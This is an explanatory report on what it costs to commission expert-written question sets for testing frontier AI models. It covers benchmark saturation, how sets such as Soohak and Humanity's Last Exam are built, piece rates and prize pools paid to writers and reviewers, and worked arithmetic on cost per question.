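# What It Costs to Commission Expert-Written Question Sets for Testing Frontier AI

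## What a question set contains and how its cost is counted

A question set is a fixed collection of questions that developers and outside evaluators use to score AI models. It is one kind of benchmark, or standardised test. Every question has a reference answer and usually a worked solution, which lets another expert follow the reasoning. A program or a second AI model marks the tested model's response against the reference answer. Because the marking is automatic, most sets favour short answers, such as a number or a choice from a list. Longer tasks need a marking scheme, or rubric. *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a science set from OpenAI in which each research task has a ten-point rubric and seven points count as success.

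Developers use the scores to track progress and decide which models to deploy, and policymakers use them too. These uses require scores that distinguish between models. A set is saturated when the top models score too high for it to distinguish between them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for saturation: the best models' scores are statistically indistinguishable, and they are close to the highest level the set seems to allow. If only the first condition holds, the paper calls this stagnation, because a better model may still score higher.

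They also turn the idea into a number. Take the best score and the fifth-best score, and divide the gap between them by the standard error of that gap. Call the result R. The saturation index is then

S = exp(−R²),

which approaches 1 as the gap sinks into the noise. (The standard error treats a set of *n* questions as if it had only √*n*, which stops very large sets from looking more precise than they are.) For an illustrative set of 400 questions on which the best model scores 92% and the fifth 88%, S is about 0.84, which falls in the band that Akhtar and colleagues label high. With scores of 60% and 20% it is practically zero. The index cannot see the ceiling, so five models all stuck near 10% would also get a high value. With that caveat, Akhtar and colleagues found saturation in 29 of the 60 sets they examined.

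### Why specialists write the questions

Expert-written tests can quickly become too easy for AI models. GPQA is a set of multiple-choice science questions by PhD-level writers. According to Wang and colleagues, GPT-4 scored 39% when the set was released in November 2023, compared with 70% for human experts. Two years later, GPT-5.2 scored 92%.

GPQA consists of graduate-level questions, which have a known, short answer but take postgraduate training in the field to solve. A research-level question draws on current research and would take a specialist days or weeks. In practice, the distinction is not sharp. The "research" tasks in OpenAI's FrontierScience should take a scientist at least three to five hours, which is well short of days, and many mathematics sets mix the two kinds.

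*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) explains the shift towards specialists by arguing that a useful question must defeat current models, have a well-defined correct answer, and be something a human can write with reasonable effort. As models improve, the need to defeat them pushes writers towards the edge of human expertise, where few people can work and those who can are slow. Making questions longer or more convoluted does not help much, because they tend to become ambiguous faster than they become hard. Software can generate questions only in fields with formal rules, such as coding and parts of mathematics.

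### From recruitment to release

*Soohak* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes in unusual detail how such a set is made. Soohak contains 1,141 mathematics questions, including those in its easier companion set, and the team assembled it for a South Korean government project between August and December 2025.

The team began by recruiting contributors, mostly by email. Of the 86 people whose questions it accepted through its own submission system, 72 were recruited through direct approaches to mathematics departments, faculty and PhD students, and 14 came through the website. The team also bought 112 problems in bulk from ScienceBench, a separate project that collects PhD-level exercises, which added another 19 contributors. Contributors to the team's own system could choose money, authorship of the paper, or both. They also signed a confidentiality agreement and gave up all rights to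 accepted questions, so they cannot publish those questions later.

Drafting means writing the question, a complete solution and an explicit final answer. Soohak's contributors said they could write the easier problems fairly quickly, but that one problem for the hardest part of the set often took a day or more.

The draft then goes through a difficulty filter, which keeps a question only if chosen AI models fail it. Soohak had three levels. A question that only small or mid-size open models failed went into the easier companion set. A question could enter the hardest part through the submission system only if every large open model on the panel, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B, failed it. The level also determined the fee. OpenAI filtered FrontierScience questions with its own internal models, so Wang and colleagues expect the finished set to be somewhat biased against those models.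 Writers may also get to revise a question that doesn't pass. For *Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox* (2026), PhD students built science problems from theoretical papers and edited each one until it met the difficulty criteria.

If the reference answer is wrong, a model that solves the problem correctly is counted as having failed, and the faulty question passes the filter. That is one reason for the next step, the check, in which an expert reviews or independently solves a question that someone else wrote. Both are called review or validation, but they take very different amounts of work. FrontierScience required at least one independent expert review for each olympiad-style question and at least two for each research task, followed by a further review of the whole set. For Soohak, two members of the team compared the models' solutions with the writer's and queried any disagreement. The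 team did not commission an independent solution of every problem, because people able to supply one were too hard to find. An outside organisation later examined a random sample and flagged about 5% of it, though in some of those cases the evaluator had misunderstood the question.

The checks lead to revisions. Soohak corrected 87 submissions after writing back to their contributors, and dropped those whose contributors didn't reply. FrontierScience removed any question on which its writer and reviewer didn't agree.

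A question set's yield, the share of drafts that survive to the final set, can't always be calculated from the number of published questions. OpenAI published 160 of its more than 700 FrontierScience questions, but it kept the others in reserve to detect whether models had trained on the public ones, so dividing 160 by 700 would be misleading. Rejected questions can also be useful. Soohak includes 99 ill-posed questions, all from rejected submissions, to test whether a model notices that a problem has no proper answer.

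The last step is keeping the questions secret, because a question loses most of its value once its answer enters a model's training data. For Soohak, only the two reviewers could see a submission before its writer agreed to its inclusion, contributors had to keep drafts out of public chatbots, and the team postponed public release until late 2026. Sometimes even the customer lacks full access, as with FrontierMath. OpenAI owns 300 of the problems but has no access to 50 of the solutions (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024, *FrontierMath*).

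### Four meanings of "cost per question"

Each of these steps takes somebody's time or money, and "cost per question" can refer to almost any part of that total, so it helps to distinguish four amounts.

The advertised fee is what a commissioner offers for one draft or one check. *Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox* gives fees of 2,500 yuan (roughly $350) for a question and 350 yuan (roughly $50) for a check.

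The payment per accepted question is the total paid to writers divided by the number of questions in the final set. It equals the fee per draft if the commissioner pays only for accepted drafts, and is higher if the commissioner also pays for rejected ones.

The full cost per question also includes checks and all expenses not tied to a particular draft, such as staff, software, model runs, legal work and translation.

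The cost per sound question is that full cost divided by the number of questions that are unambiguous and have a correct reference answer. If a tenth of the questions are faulty, the same budget buys a tenth fewer usable ones.

The full cost follows from a short calculation. Let *w* be the writing fee, *r* the fee per check, *k* the number of checks per draft, *F* the fixed costs and *N* the size of the final set. Let *s* be the yield, counted from the drafts that reach a checker. To end with *N* questions the commissioner needs *N*/*s* such drafts. If it pays for all of them, each draft costs *w* + *kr*, and the cost per question in the final set is

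(w + kr)/s + F/N.

If it pays writers only for accepted drafts, it still has to pay for checking all of them, and the cost is

w + kr/s + F/N.

In an illustrative case with *w* = $100, *r* = $20, *k* = 2 and *s* = 0.25, each finished question requires four drafts. If every writer is paid, a finished question costs 4 × ($100 + $40) = $560. If only the successful writer is paid, it costs $100 + 4 × $40 = $260. Both figures exclude fixed costs. The table, whose figures are all illustrative, adds $100,000 in fixed costs spread over 500 questions and assumes that 90% of the finished questions are sound.

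| Amount | Every draft paid | Only accepted drafts paid |
|---|---|---|
| Advertised fee | $100 | $100 |
| Payment per accepted question | $400 | $100 |
| Full cost per question | $760 | $460 |
| Cost per sound question | $844 | $511 |

The $300 difference between the two schemes is the price of three rejected drafts. Under the second scheme, writers still produce those drafts but aren't paid for them. A writer with an average chance of acceptance can expect $25 per draft, and would need a fee of $400 to expect the original $100. At that fee the second scheme also costs $560 before fixed costs, so it saves nothing. Payment on acceptance saves money only to the extent that writers accept less than $400, perhaps because they want authorship or think their own drafts are better than average.

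Some payment schemes split the risk of rejection between the writer and the commissioner. *ELAIPBench* (2025), which tests whether models understand AI research papers, paid writers 30 yuan for each question plus a bonus of 30 or 60 yuan for quality at the verification stages. Under such a scheme, a higher rejection rate raises the base pay spent per accepted question but not the bonus for a successful one.

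The difficulty filter usually runs before the checks, so a draft that fails it takes no reviewer time. But a commissioner that also pays for those drafts must divide the writing fee by the filter's pass rate as well as by *s*. In the example, a pass rate of one half would raise the writing cost from $400 to $800 per finished question. The cost of checking can also be missing from *r* entirely. Soohak's two reviewers were members of the team, so their time belongs in *F*, and a comparison of checking fees would leave it out.

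### What sources disclose

Soohak paid only for accepted questions, and only until each part of the set was full. Son and colleagues report payments of $36 to $3,623 per question, from a pool of $260,000. Of the 101 people who submitted through the team's system, 15 had nothing accepted. The government funding for the project was about $550,000, so counting only the pool would leave out more than half of the budget. Averaged over all 1,141 questions, the pool comes to about $228 per question and the funding to about $482. Both are rough unit costs, because the pool is an allocation that may differ from what the team spent, and the funding also supported the first round of model testing.

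The gap between unit fees and full cost can be far wider in tests for people. *A Pragmatic Future for NAEP* (National Academies, 2022) put the average cost of creating and reviewing one item for the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a US programme of school tests, at about $3,700. Roughly half of new items failed in trials with pupils, so each usable item cost about $7,400. But the item-development contract cost $16.3 million a year for about 300 usable items, or some $54,000 each, even though other contracts covered most of the expense of the trials. The contract also covered translation, questionnaires and administration, but the panel wrote that it did not understand how such activities could account for most of the money. An AI question set needs no trials with pupils, and testing a draft on a few models is cheap, but its unit fees also leave out staff and overheads.

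There seems to be no survey of what the makers of AI question sets disclose, so any general statement rests on individual cases. In these, fees and prize pools are the easiest figures to find. Yields, reviewers' pay and staff costs are disclosed much less consistently, and a full cost that someone could check line by line is rare. Writers then tend to use a published figure in place of the full cost. *EternalMath* (2026), which builds mathematics questions automatically from research papers, compares its own low costs with the $500,000 prize pool of Humanity's Last Exam, a large academic question set (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). It treats the pool as a reflection of the labour involved, but the pool pays only the winners and leaves out everyone else's unpaid hours and the organisers' own work.

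When no total is published, outsiders have to estimate it. Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026) did this in *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* for GDPval, OpenAI's set of workplace tasks from 44 occupations. For each occupation, they multiplied 30 tasks by five reviews per task, 109 minutes per review and the mean hourly wage. The total was $566,296, or about $429 for each of the 1,320 tasks. This figure covers only *kr* in the notation above. It leaves out *w* because OpenAI had not reported how long drafting took. The 109 minutes also come from a different job, grading models' finished work. Wan and colleagues rate their confidence in the estimate as low to medium and think the true cost was probably higher.

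## What experts are paid to write and check graduate-level questions

Most published pay for question writing is a piece rate, a fixed fee for each question written or check completed. The figures range from $2 to $540 for a question and from 40 cents to about $50 for a check. Differences in wages explain some of that range, but differences in how long a question takes explain more. Research papers report what a team paid, while advertisements give what a company offered, often as a maximum.

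### Crowd-written questions

As late as 2022, researchers could buy useful test questions from crowd workers, who do small paid tasks through a website. For *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Difficult?*, Sugawara, Nangia and colleagues (2022) collected 4,340 multiple-choice questions through Amazon Mechanical Turk. A worker read a short passage, such as a children's story or part of a Wikipedia article, and wrote one question about it with four possible answers. Workers were paid $2 per question, which the team estimated came to about $15 an hour, or about eight minutes per question. They needed no degree, but they had to be based in the United States, Canada or the United Kingdom and pass tests in answering and writing questions. Only about the top half of those who took the writing test advanced to the main task.

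Five workers then answered each question. They earned $2 for a batch of five questions, or 40 cents per answer, so the five answers to one question cost as much as writing it. The team used two of those answers to test whether the question was valid and the other three to measure how well people score on the set. That works out to 80 cents per question for quality control and $1.20 for the human comparison score.

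To keep the checkers careful, the team made about one task in ten a question whose answer it already knew. Workers who got at least 80% of these right earned a 50-cent bonus, and those who got fewer than 60% right lost access to later rounds. This safeguard is inexpensive when plenty of trusted questions already exist, but for a new set at the edge of a specialist field, someone would first have to write and verify them.

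Half of the questions also went through a difficulty filter. As soon as a worker submitted a question, a language model tried to answer it, and the worker earned an extra $1 if the model got it wrong. After three failed attempts to write a question the model got wrong, the worker could submit the question anyway and still collect the $2. The filter slightly lowered quality, with 88.7% of the filtered questions proving valid, compared with 92.0% of the others. If every writer in the filtered half had earned the bonus, a valid question would have cost $5.64, compared with $4.35 without the filter. These calculated costs exclude the website's commission and the checkers' bonuses.

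For that premium of at most 30%, the team got much harder questions. People outscored the average of eight other models by 7.5 percentage points on the unfiltered half and by 18.3 points on the filtered half. The added difficulty cost little because an ordinary careful reader could still find questions that the models of the time got wrong.

### Specialist questions at about $50

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) report in *The WMDP Benchmark* that their 4,157 multiple-choice questions cost over $200,000 to develop. The questions test for knowledge that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or attack computer systems. Academics and technical consultants wrote them, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one.

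Dividing the total by the number of questions gives at least $48 or so each, since the total was "over" $200,000. That has to cover the checks as well as the writing. If each of two checks cost a fifth of the writing fee, as in the 2022 crowd study, the writer would get about $34. The true split could be quite different. The total may also leave out staff time at the roughly twenty organisations the paper's authors come from.

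These questions also did not have to be too hard for the strongest models, which made them easier to write than those in most expert-written sets. Li and colleagues wanted to test methods for removing hazardous knowledge from a model while leaving its other abilities intact. Such a test works better if the model can answer the questions at the start, because otherwise there is no knowledge to remove.

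### Advertised fees for questions that defeat models

Companies that want questions current models cannot answer have advertised considerably higher pay. In *Outsmart Artificial Intelligence with Your Human Brilliance* (2025), Outlier, a freelance platform owned by the AI data supplier Scale AI, offered up to $318 for a qualifying problem with its solution. Outlier presented the work as part of Humanity's Last Exam, the academic question set that also had a prize pool. Applicants had to hold or be studying for a master's degree or PhD, and to have attended a university ranked in the top 200.

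The $318 is a maximum, and Outlier did not advertise an average. It said that rates varied with quality, accuracy and time spent. In a version of the page for physicists, Outlier also offered up to $50 an hour. If both maximums apply to the same work, $318 would pay for about 6.4 hours at the top hourly rate.

Outlier's *Humanity's Finest* advertised the highest fee in this group, up to $540 per problem and solution. The advertisement, which was removed from the job site Built In on 21 July 2025, called for problems at "PhD+ level" that the best models could not solve. But Outlier planned to make the resulting data available to partner AI laboratories and to study which data most improve a model's reasoning. The fee therefore shows what buyers interested in training could pay for hard questions, which may be more than a test set's budget would allow.

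Snorkel AI, a US data company, advertised lower fees. In early 2025, its *Data Annotator* advertisement for physicists offered $50 per accepted question and $10 per peer review. Applicants had to be based in the United States and hold a master's degree or doctorate in the subject. The company offered the same rates in an advertisement that wasn't limited to physics.

Snorkel AI offered physicians more. Its *Expert Contributor* advertisement for medical specialties listed $80 per accepted question and the same $10 per review, and required a medical degree and at least the second year of residency. Unlike the physicists, physicians were also guaranteed at least $20 for every question they submitted. A reposted Snorkel AI advertisement for lawyers gives only a range of $10 to $100 per task, without separating writing from review.

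Snorkel told the physicists that they could easily make $50 or more an hour, and the physicians $80 or more. Each figure equals the fee for one accepted question, so someone who only writes would need one acceptance every hour to earn that much. A physicist who spends an hour on each draft and has half of them accepted would earn $25 an hour. A physician would earn $50 at the same pace and acceptance rate, because physicians also get $20 for each rejected draft.

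Snorkel AI also ran a more demanding project in mathematics, the sciences and economics, which offered $100 for each "AI stumper" that passed an internal evaluation, with a normal limit of five a day. On its own job board, the company advertised another version of the role with a guaranteed minimum of $1,000 a week for 20 to 30 hours, or about $33 to $50 an hour, plus extra pay when the team reached its targets. The guarantee shifts the risk of failed attempts from the writer to the company. A contributor paid per stumper would need ten accepted a week to earn the same $1,000, or one every two to three hours.

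The highest Snorkel rates come from the weakest source, an undated listing on OpenTrain AI, a marketplace for freelance data work. The listing, which Snorkel did not post, describes a Snorkel project called Gauss HLE, with fees of $74 to $127 per accepted question in computing and engineering, and $16 to $27 for reviewing a question or settling a dispute about one. The poster planned to have hired workers use the poster's own Snorkel account, and the pay field shows $35 per "label". If a label means a question, the poster would keep more than half of the fee, and the writer would receive less than the physicists in Snorkel's advertisement.

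Snorkel AI's public recruitment pages confirm how it pays experts but don't establish how much. In *Power the future of specialized AI*, the company promises payment for every approved question and every completed peer review, with payouts that vary by project. In *Join our expert community*, it tells physicists that rates depend on task complexity and experience.

### What academic teams have paid

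Academic teams often report smaller sums, though the work involved varies widely. *ELAIPBench*, the set on AI research papers, has a base fee of 30 yuan per question. Its 403 questions cost about 50,000 yuan in total, or about 124 yuan ($17) each. The team recruited 20 people from top universities, mostly master's and PhD students. Ten wrote questions and ten checked them.

A question had to pass three tests, and most of the pay depended on the results:

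1. Three fairly small AI models tried to answer it from the full paper. If any of them succeeded, the writer had to make the question harder. Two thirds of the questions (67%) failed at the first attempt.
2. A checker tried to answer it from passages that the writer had quoted as evidence. A correct answer earned both of them a 30-yuan bonus. After a wrong answer neither got the bonus, and the writer had to revise. The initial failure rate here was 38%.
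3. Another checker tried to answer it from the full paper alone, with a target of 20 minutes. A correct answer in time earned the checker 30 yuan and cost the writer the bonus. A slow correct answer earned the writer 30 yuan, and a wrong one earned the writer 60.

In the final set, the last checkers answered 85 questions correctly in time, 109 correctly but late, and 209 incorrectly. Applying the published payment rules to these counts gives a total of about 52,000 yuan, close to the reported cost. That works out to an average of about 93 yuan ($13) per question for writers and about 36 yuan ($5) for the two checkers combined. This estimate assumes that writers of the easiest questions lost all their bonuses and that checkers earned only bonuses. The instructions also mention a base reward for checking the evidence, but give no amount.

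The scheme pays a writer most when another expert gets the answer wrong. This encourages difficult questions, but it would also reward an ambiguous question or a wrong reference answer. The main protection against these is the earlier check, in which somebody had to reach the writer's answer from the evidence.

*KoBLEX* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) cut the cost of writing by having GPT-4o draft questions from Korean statutes and then check them to remove weak drafts. One law graduate or student revised each remaining question, and three legal experts rated it. The team paid 100,000 won (about $75) for a package of 20 revisions and 60 ratings, which covered 20 drafts at about $3.75 each. The final set has 226 questions, and the cost per accepted question is higher than $3.75 because the team also paid for work on drafts it later dropped.

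The team estimated that a package took about 2.5 hours, which puts the pay at roughly $30 an hour, or four times the Korean minimum wage. The questions were cheap because the experts spent less than two minutes on the average item, which is little time to correct a legal question or even to rate one carefully.

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) paid a low wage for work on *MRMR*, a test for search systems that took its expert-level questions from an existing set. University students judged whether particular documents would help someone answer a question, and looked for a better document if none did. They earned $7 an hour, adjusted by about 10% for quality, which the team describes as competitive with teaching assistants' pay at the students' universities. A question took 10 minutes to label and 4 minutes to validate, so the two steps cost about $1.17 and $0.47, not including the cost of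 writing the question.

Existing questions can nevertheless require a lot of expert time. *Classroom Final Exam* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses science and engineering problems that instructors had already set in university homework and exams. Seventeen experts educated to at least master's level spent 945 hours on screening, revision and quality control. The final set has 449 questions, so the work took 2.1 hours per question kept, including time spent on questions that were rejected. The experts also had to verify a step-by-step breakdown of the reasoning in each solution.

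Spending 2.1 hours vetting an old exam question would cost about $15 at the $7 an hour that Zhang and colleagues paid, $63 at $30 an hour, and $105 at $50 an hour. These figures are illustrations, not reported payments, but the highest is twice what Snorkel AI offered a physicist for writing a new question.

The table puts the main figures side by side. Yuan amounts use the same exchange rate as before, about 7.1 to the dollar.

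| Source | Date | Work covered | Writing | One check | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sugawara and colleagues | 2022 | Crowd-written reading questions | $2, plus $1 if the model failed | $0.40 | Reported payment |
| Li and colleagues | 2024 | Questions on hazardous knowledge | About $48, including checks | Included | Arithmetic from a reported total |
| Snorkel AI, physics | Early 2025 | Graduate-level questions | $50 if accepted | $10 | Advertised rate |
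| Snorkel AI, medicine | Early 2025 | Questions by physicians | $80 if accepted, otherwise $20 | $10 | Advertised rate |
| Snorkel AI, stumpers | Early 2025 | Questions that defeat a model | $100 if accepted | Not advertised | Advertised rate |
| Outlier | 2025 | Problem with solution | Up to $318 | Not advertised | Advertised ceiling |
| Outlier, PhD+ | 2025 | Problem with solution, also for training research | Up to $540 | Not advertised | Advertised ceiling |
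| OpenTrain AI | Undated | Computing and engineering questions | $74–127 if accepted | $16–27 | Third-party advertisement |
| *ELAIPBench* | 2025 | Questions on AI papers | About $13 | About $5 for two | Arithmetic from published rules |
| Lee and colleagues | 2025 | Revising and rating AI-written legal questions | About $3.75, including three ratings | Included | Arithmetic from a reported payment |
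| Zhang and colleagues | 2025 | Labelling documents for existing questions | $1.17 (labelling) | $0.47 | Arithmetic from reported pay and time |
| Gao and colleagues | 2026 | Vetting existing course questions | None | 2.1 hours in all | Arithmetic from reported hours |

### The price of a check

When commissioners price writing and checking separately, one check usually costs between an eighth and a quarter of the writing fee. The ratio was 0.20 for the crowd workers and Snorkel's physicists, about 0.13 for Snorkel's physicians, 0.14 in *Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox*, and about 0.21 at both ends of the range in the OpenTrain listing. The two checks in *ELAIPBench* average about a fifth of the writer's pay, if the reconstruction above is right.

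The similarity is misleading, because these checkers were not all doing the same work. If writers and checkers earn the same hourly wage, the ratio of their fees is just the ratio of the times they spend:

check fee / writing fee = time per check / time per question.

The crowd workers checked each question by answering it themselves. At $15 an hour, 40 cents pays for 96 seconds, which is plausible for a multiple-choice question about a short passage. At Snorkel, $10 pays for 12 minutes of a physicist's time at the advertised $50 an hour, or seven and a half minutes of a physician's time at $80 an hour. In that time a specialist can read a worked solution, look for an obvious mistake and judge whether the wording is clear. Solving a problem designed to be too hard for a leading AI model would usually take far longer.

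A fee of $10 therefore suggests that Snorkel was mostly paying reviewers to read the solution. The OpenTrain listing supports this, since it describes a review as an assessment of a submission's accuracy, difficulty and quality. Reading a solution is a weaker test than solving the question, because a reader can accept a hidden assumption that they would have noticed if they had had to solve it themselves.

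Paying an expert to solve a question independently can easily cost more than paying one to write it, because the writer may build the problem around a result they already know, while the solver has to derive it. At $50 an hour, the three to five hours needed for one of OpenAI's FrontierScience research tasks would cost $150 to $250, or three to five times what Snorkel offered physicists for writing a question. That is a large extra expense for a team that has budgeted only a fifth of the writing fee for checks.

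Solutions can be bought more cheaply by paying only for success, as *ELAIPBench* did at its last stage. The checker at that stage earned the 30-yuan bonus on only 85 of the 403 final questions, an average of about 6 yuan (less than $1) per question. But this arrangement pays least for the hardest questions, where careful checking matters most. After 20 minutes on a question, a checker could no longer earn the bonus, although a wrong answer still carried a larger penalty than a late one.

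The ratio of fees also understates checking's share of the budget, because Snorkel offered to pay for reviews of rejected drafts too. Suppose every physics draft gets one review. If half the drafts pass, Snorkel pays $70 in total for each accepted question, including two reviews. If one in four passes, the total is $90. If one in five passes, the reviews cost $50 per accepted question, as much as the writing.

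The guaranteed minimum further raises the cost of medical questions. With one review per draft and half the drafts accepted, each finished question costs $120: $80 for the accepted draft, $20 for the rejected one and $20 for two reviews. With one in four accepted, it costs $180, which is $90 more than a physics question at the same acceptance rate, although the advertised difference is $30. Snorkel's actual acceptance rates and the number of reviews per draft could change these totals considerably.

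### Why the fees differ

A piece rate is roughly an hourly wage multiplied by the expected number of hours, so the increase in fees since 2022 can be split between higher wages and longer working time. Snorkel's $50 fee for a physics question was 25 times the $2 fee for a crowd question. The advertised hourly wage was 3.3 times as high, and the implied working time was 7.5 times as long, an hour instead of eight minutes. Outlier's maximum fee of $318 is 159 times the crowd fee, which implies about 48 times the working time at the same $50 hourly wage.

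These multiples are rough, because recruiters have an incentive to make hourly earnings look good and both of Outlier's figures are maximums. The known hourly wages range from $7 for the students labelling documents to $80 for physicians, a factor of about eleven, which is too small to explain a spread from $2 to several hundred dollars per question.

The writers' country also explains less of the difference in pay than one might expect. The writers for *ELAIPBench* earned an average of about 93 yuan per question on the reconstruction above, while *Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox* paid 2,500 yuan, about 27 times as much. Writing a multiple-choice question about a paper the writer knows well is a much smaller job than building a new science problem from theoretical work. The Korean legal experts earned about twice as much per hour as the crowd workers in the United States, Canada and the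 United Kingdom.

A commissioner can still limit its pool of writers by restricting where they live. Snorkel accepted only people in the United States for its physics and medical projects. Outlier recruited more widely, and its page includes a testimonial from a computer scientist in Vietnam. Outlier advertised the same maximum pay to everyone, but actual rates varied, so we can't tell from the maximum whether contributors in different countries earned the same.

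Credentials have a clearer effect, at least within one company. Snorkel's physicians earned 60% more than its physicists for an accepted question. Both groups earned $10 for a review, so the ratio of checking pay to writing pay is lower in medicine. This pattern doesn't hold across companies and projects. The OpenTrain listing requires a master's degree or four years' professional experience, which is less than a medical degree and residency, yet the top of its pay range is well above the physicians' $80. A later date or harder questions could explain the higher pay, but the listing doesn't include enough information to tell.

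Earnings also depend on whether writers are paid for rejected drafts. Snorkel's $100 stumper pays no more per draft, on average, than its $50 physics question if it is only half as likely to be accepted. The crowd workers in 2022, by contrast, kept their basic fee even when the model answered correctly.

Experts are also offered rewards other than money. Outlier offered contributors the chance to co-author a research paper and to meet other experts at an all-expenses-paid event. Snorkel promised recognition for work on an open-source benchmark. A publication is probably worth more to a doctoral student than to a practising physician, so it is hard to infer the market price of an expert's time from the fee for a well-known academic test.

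Recruiters do not always distinguish between questions for testing AI and questions for training it. Outlier described its project as both a test of AI and a way to help train frontier models. Snorkel AI mentioned a new benchmark in its early 2025 advertisements, but on its general recruitment page it says it wants experts to create training data. Both uses need people who can write a hard question and a reliable solution, so anyone commissioning a test set has to compete with buyers of training data for the same specialists.

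## Prizes for questions that models cannot answer

A prize scheme fixes the commissioner's bill at the start, whereas the total for a scheme that pays a fee for each accepted question isn't known until the commissioner stops accepting them. The commissioner announces a sum and awards it only to the best questions, or to those that a named model can't answer. Scale AI, which owns Outlier, and the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, used prizes to build Humanity's Last Exam.

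### The offer

In September 2024, the Center for AI Safety's *Submit Your Toughest Questions for Humanity's Last Exam* offered $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500, a pool of $500,000. Anyone with at least one accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper about the exam, with those who had more accepted questions listed earlier. The deadline was 1 November, about six and a half weeks after Scale AI's version of the call. The organisers planned to keep a small set of questions private to catch models that had memorised the public ones, and private questions were also eligible for prizes.

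The call strongly encouraged submissions from people with at least five years in a technical job and from PhD students or above. In early trials, undergraduates' questions had tended to be too easy for the models. As a rule of thumb, a question was probably too easy if a randomly chosen undergraduate could understand it.

Writers had little way of knowing how good a question had to be to win. The call mentioned quality and novelty as possible grounds for a prize. Under the Center for AI Safety's *Competition Terms*, the organisers judged the entries themselves, and their decisions were final. Winners had to pay their own taxes and make sure they could legally accept the money. Employees and current contractors of Scale AI could not win.

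### From 70,000 attempts to 2,500 questions

Writers entered each question on a website that immediately tested it on several models. Cesare Giulio Ardito, a mathematician at the University of Manchester who had two questions accepted, described the process in a blog post, *Humanity's last exam* (2025). Three basic models answered first. If all three were wrong, two more advanced models answered, and the writer could submit the question only if both were also wrong.

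The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the exam's contributors give the formal rule in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the *Nature* version of their paper. If a question had an exact answer, every model had to get it wrong. If it was multiple-choice, one model could get it right, since that model might have guessed. The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, plus o1-mini and o1-preview for text-only questions.

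The allowance for guessing makes a large difference. If four models choose at random among five options, the chance that all four are wrong is 0.8⁴, or 41%, and the chance that no more than one is right is 82%. Without the allowance, lucky guesses would have blocked more than half of the multiple-choice questions that the models could only guess at. In *sweenesm's Shortform*, sweenesm, who submitted two five-option questions on materials science, suggested asking the models each question many times in slightly different words, which would also reduce the effect of lucky guesses.

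The organisers describe the 70,000 items that went into this filter in three ways: "more than 70,000 trial questions" in Scale AI's announcement, "over 70,000 submissions" on its leaderboard page, and "more than 70,000 attempts" in the *Nature* paper. "Attempts" fits the procedure best, because the models answered before the writer submitted anything. If a model reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, the organisers encouraged the writer to change the question, for example by altering the number of options, and each new version presumably counted as another attempt. The number of distinct questions was therefore probably well below 70,000. If writers averaged two attempts per question, it would be about 35,000.

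The models failed about 13,000 questions, which then went to human reviewers. That is 19% of the attempts, or 37% of the questions if there were 35,000 in total. In the first round, each question received one to three reviews, mainly to help its writer improve it, and 6,000 candidates remained afterwards. In the second round, organisers and expert reviewers chose which to accept.

According to Scale AI, the first public release, in January 2025, had 3,000 questions. Scale AI's leaderboard page lists 2,700, probably a count taken partway through the cleaning that followed. The organisers removed questions that had confirmed errors or that a model could easily answer with a web search, and replaced some of them from a reserve. The final public set, announced in April 2025, has 2,500 questions.

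| Stage | Number | Prize pool divided by number |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | More than 70,000 | About $7 |
| Questions that defeated the models | About 13,000 | $38 |
| Candidates after the first review | 6,000 | $83 |
| Public questions at first release | 3,000 | $167 |
| Final public questions | 2,500 | $200 |
| Questions that could win a prize | 550 | $909 |

The last column is calculated from the advertised pool and leaves out the private questions, whose number the organisers have not published. If there were 500 of them, the average for the final set would fall from $200 to $167.

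### What the pool paid for

The average of $200 per final question is a poor guide to what contributors earned. At most 550 questions won money, so at least 78% of the 2,500 public questions earned nothing. Half of the pool went to the top 50 questions. Even if every prize had gone to a different person, around 450 of the exam's nearly 1,000 contributors would have received no money.

Hyunwoo Park, who describes himself as one of the top contributors, had 14 questions accepted, 12 public and 2 private. Many were about computational game theory, and others covered algebra and general relativity. He won $500 in total, or about $36 per accepted question. For 14 accepted questions, Snorkel AI would have paid him $700 at its advertised fee for physics questions, or $1,400 at its $100 fee for stumpers. Outlier would have paid him $4,452 at its maximum of $318 per question.

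A writer with 14 questions drawn at random from the public set could have expected about three prizes, or fewer if the private questions are counted. Park's result could be bad luck, or it could be because prizes were awarded partly for novelty, which puts a writer with several similar questions at a disadvantage. Ardito thought it pointless to submit more than one question on the same topic.

The $500,000 also excludes any pay for reviewers. According to its leaderboard page, Scale AI trained experts from Outlier to review questions, all with a graduate degree in their field. It presumably paid them, but neither that page nor the *Nature* paper gives a rate. Phan and colleagues did not expect reviewers to verify a solution in full if that would take more than five minutes, so each review was probably a fairly small job.

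One to three reviews for each of 13,000 questions, plus one more for each of the 6,000 candidates, makes 19,000 to 45,000 reviews. If each cost $10, the rate at Snorkel AI, reviewing would cost roughly $190,000 to $450,000, or $76 to $180 per final question. Writing and reviewing together would then cost $276 to $380 per final question, excluding staff time and the cost of running several models on 70,000 attempts.

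Some writers may also have received fees. In 2025, after the prize deadline had passed, Outlier advertised a rate of up to $318 for work on the same exam. If any questions from that work entered the public set, Scale AI paid the set's writers more than the prize pool.

### Co-authorship as payment

For most successful writers, the only reward from the organisers was co-authorship of the paper. This cost the organisers very little, and some contributors valued it. Park notes that the paper gave him an Erdős number of 3, meaning that three steps of co-authorship link him to the mathematician Paul Erdős. Universities also publicised contributions to the exam as achievements. Queen Mary University of London's *Søren Riis and Marc Roth are joint winners of Humanity's Last Exam* presents two of its researchers as winners of a competition. The University of Arkansas' *History Graduate Student's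 Submission to 'Humanity's Last Exam' Among Top Contributions* reports a doctoral student's co-authorship.

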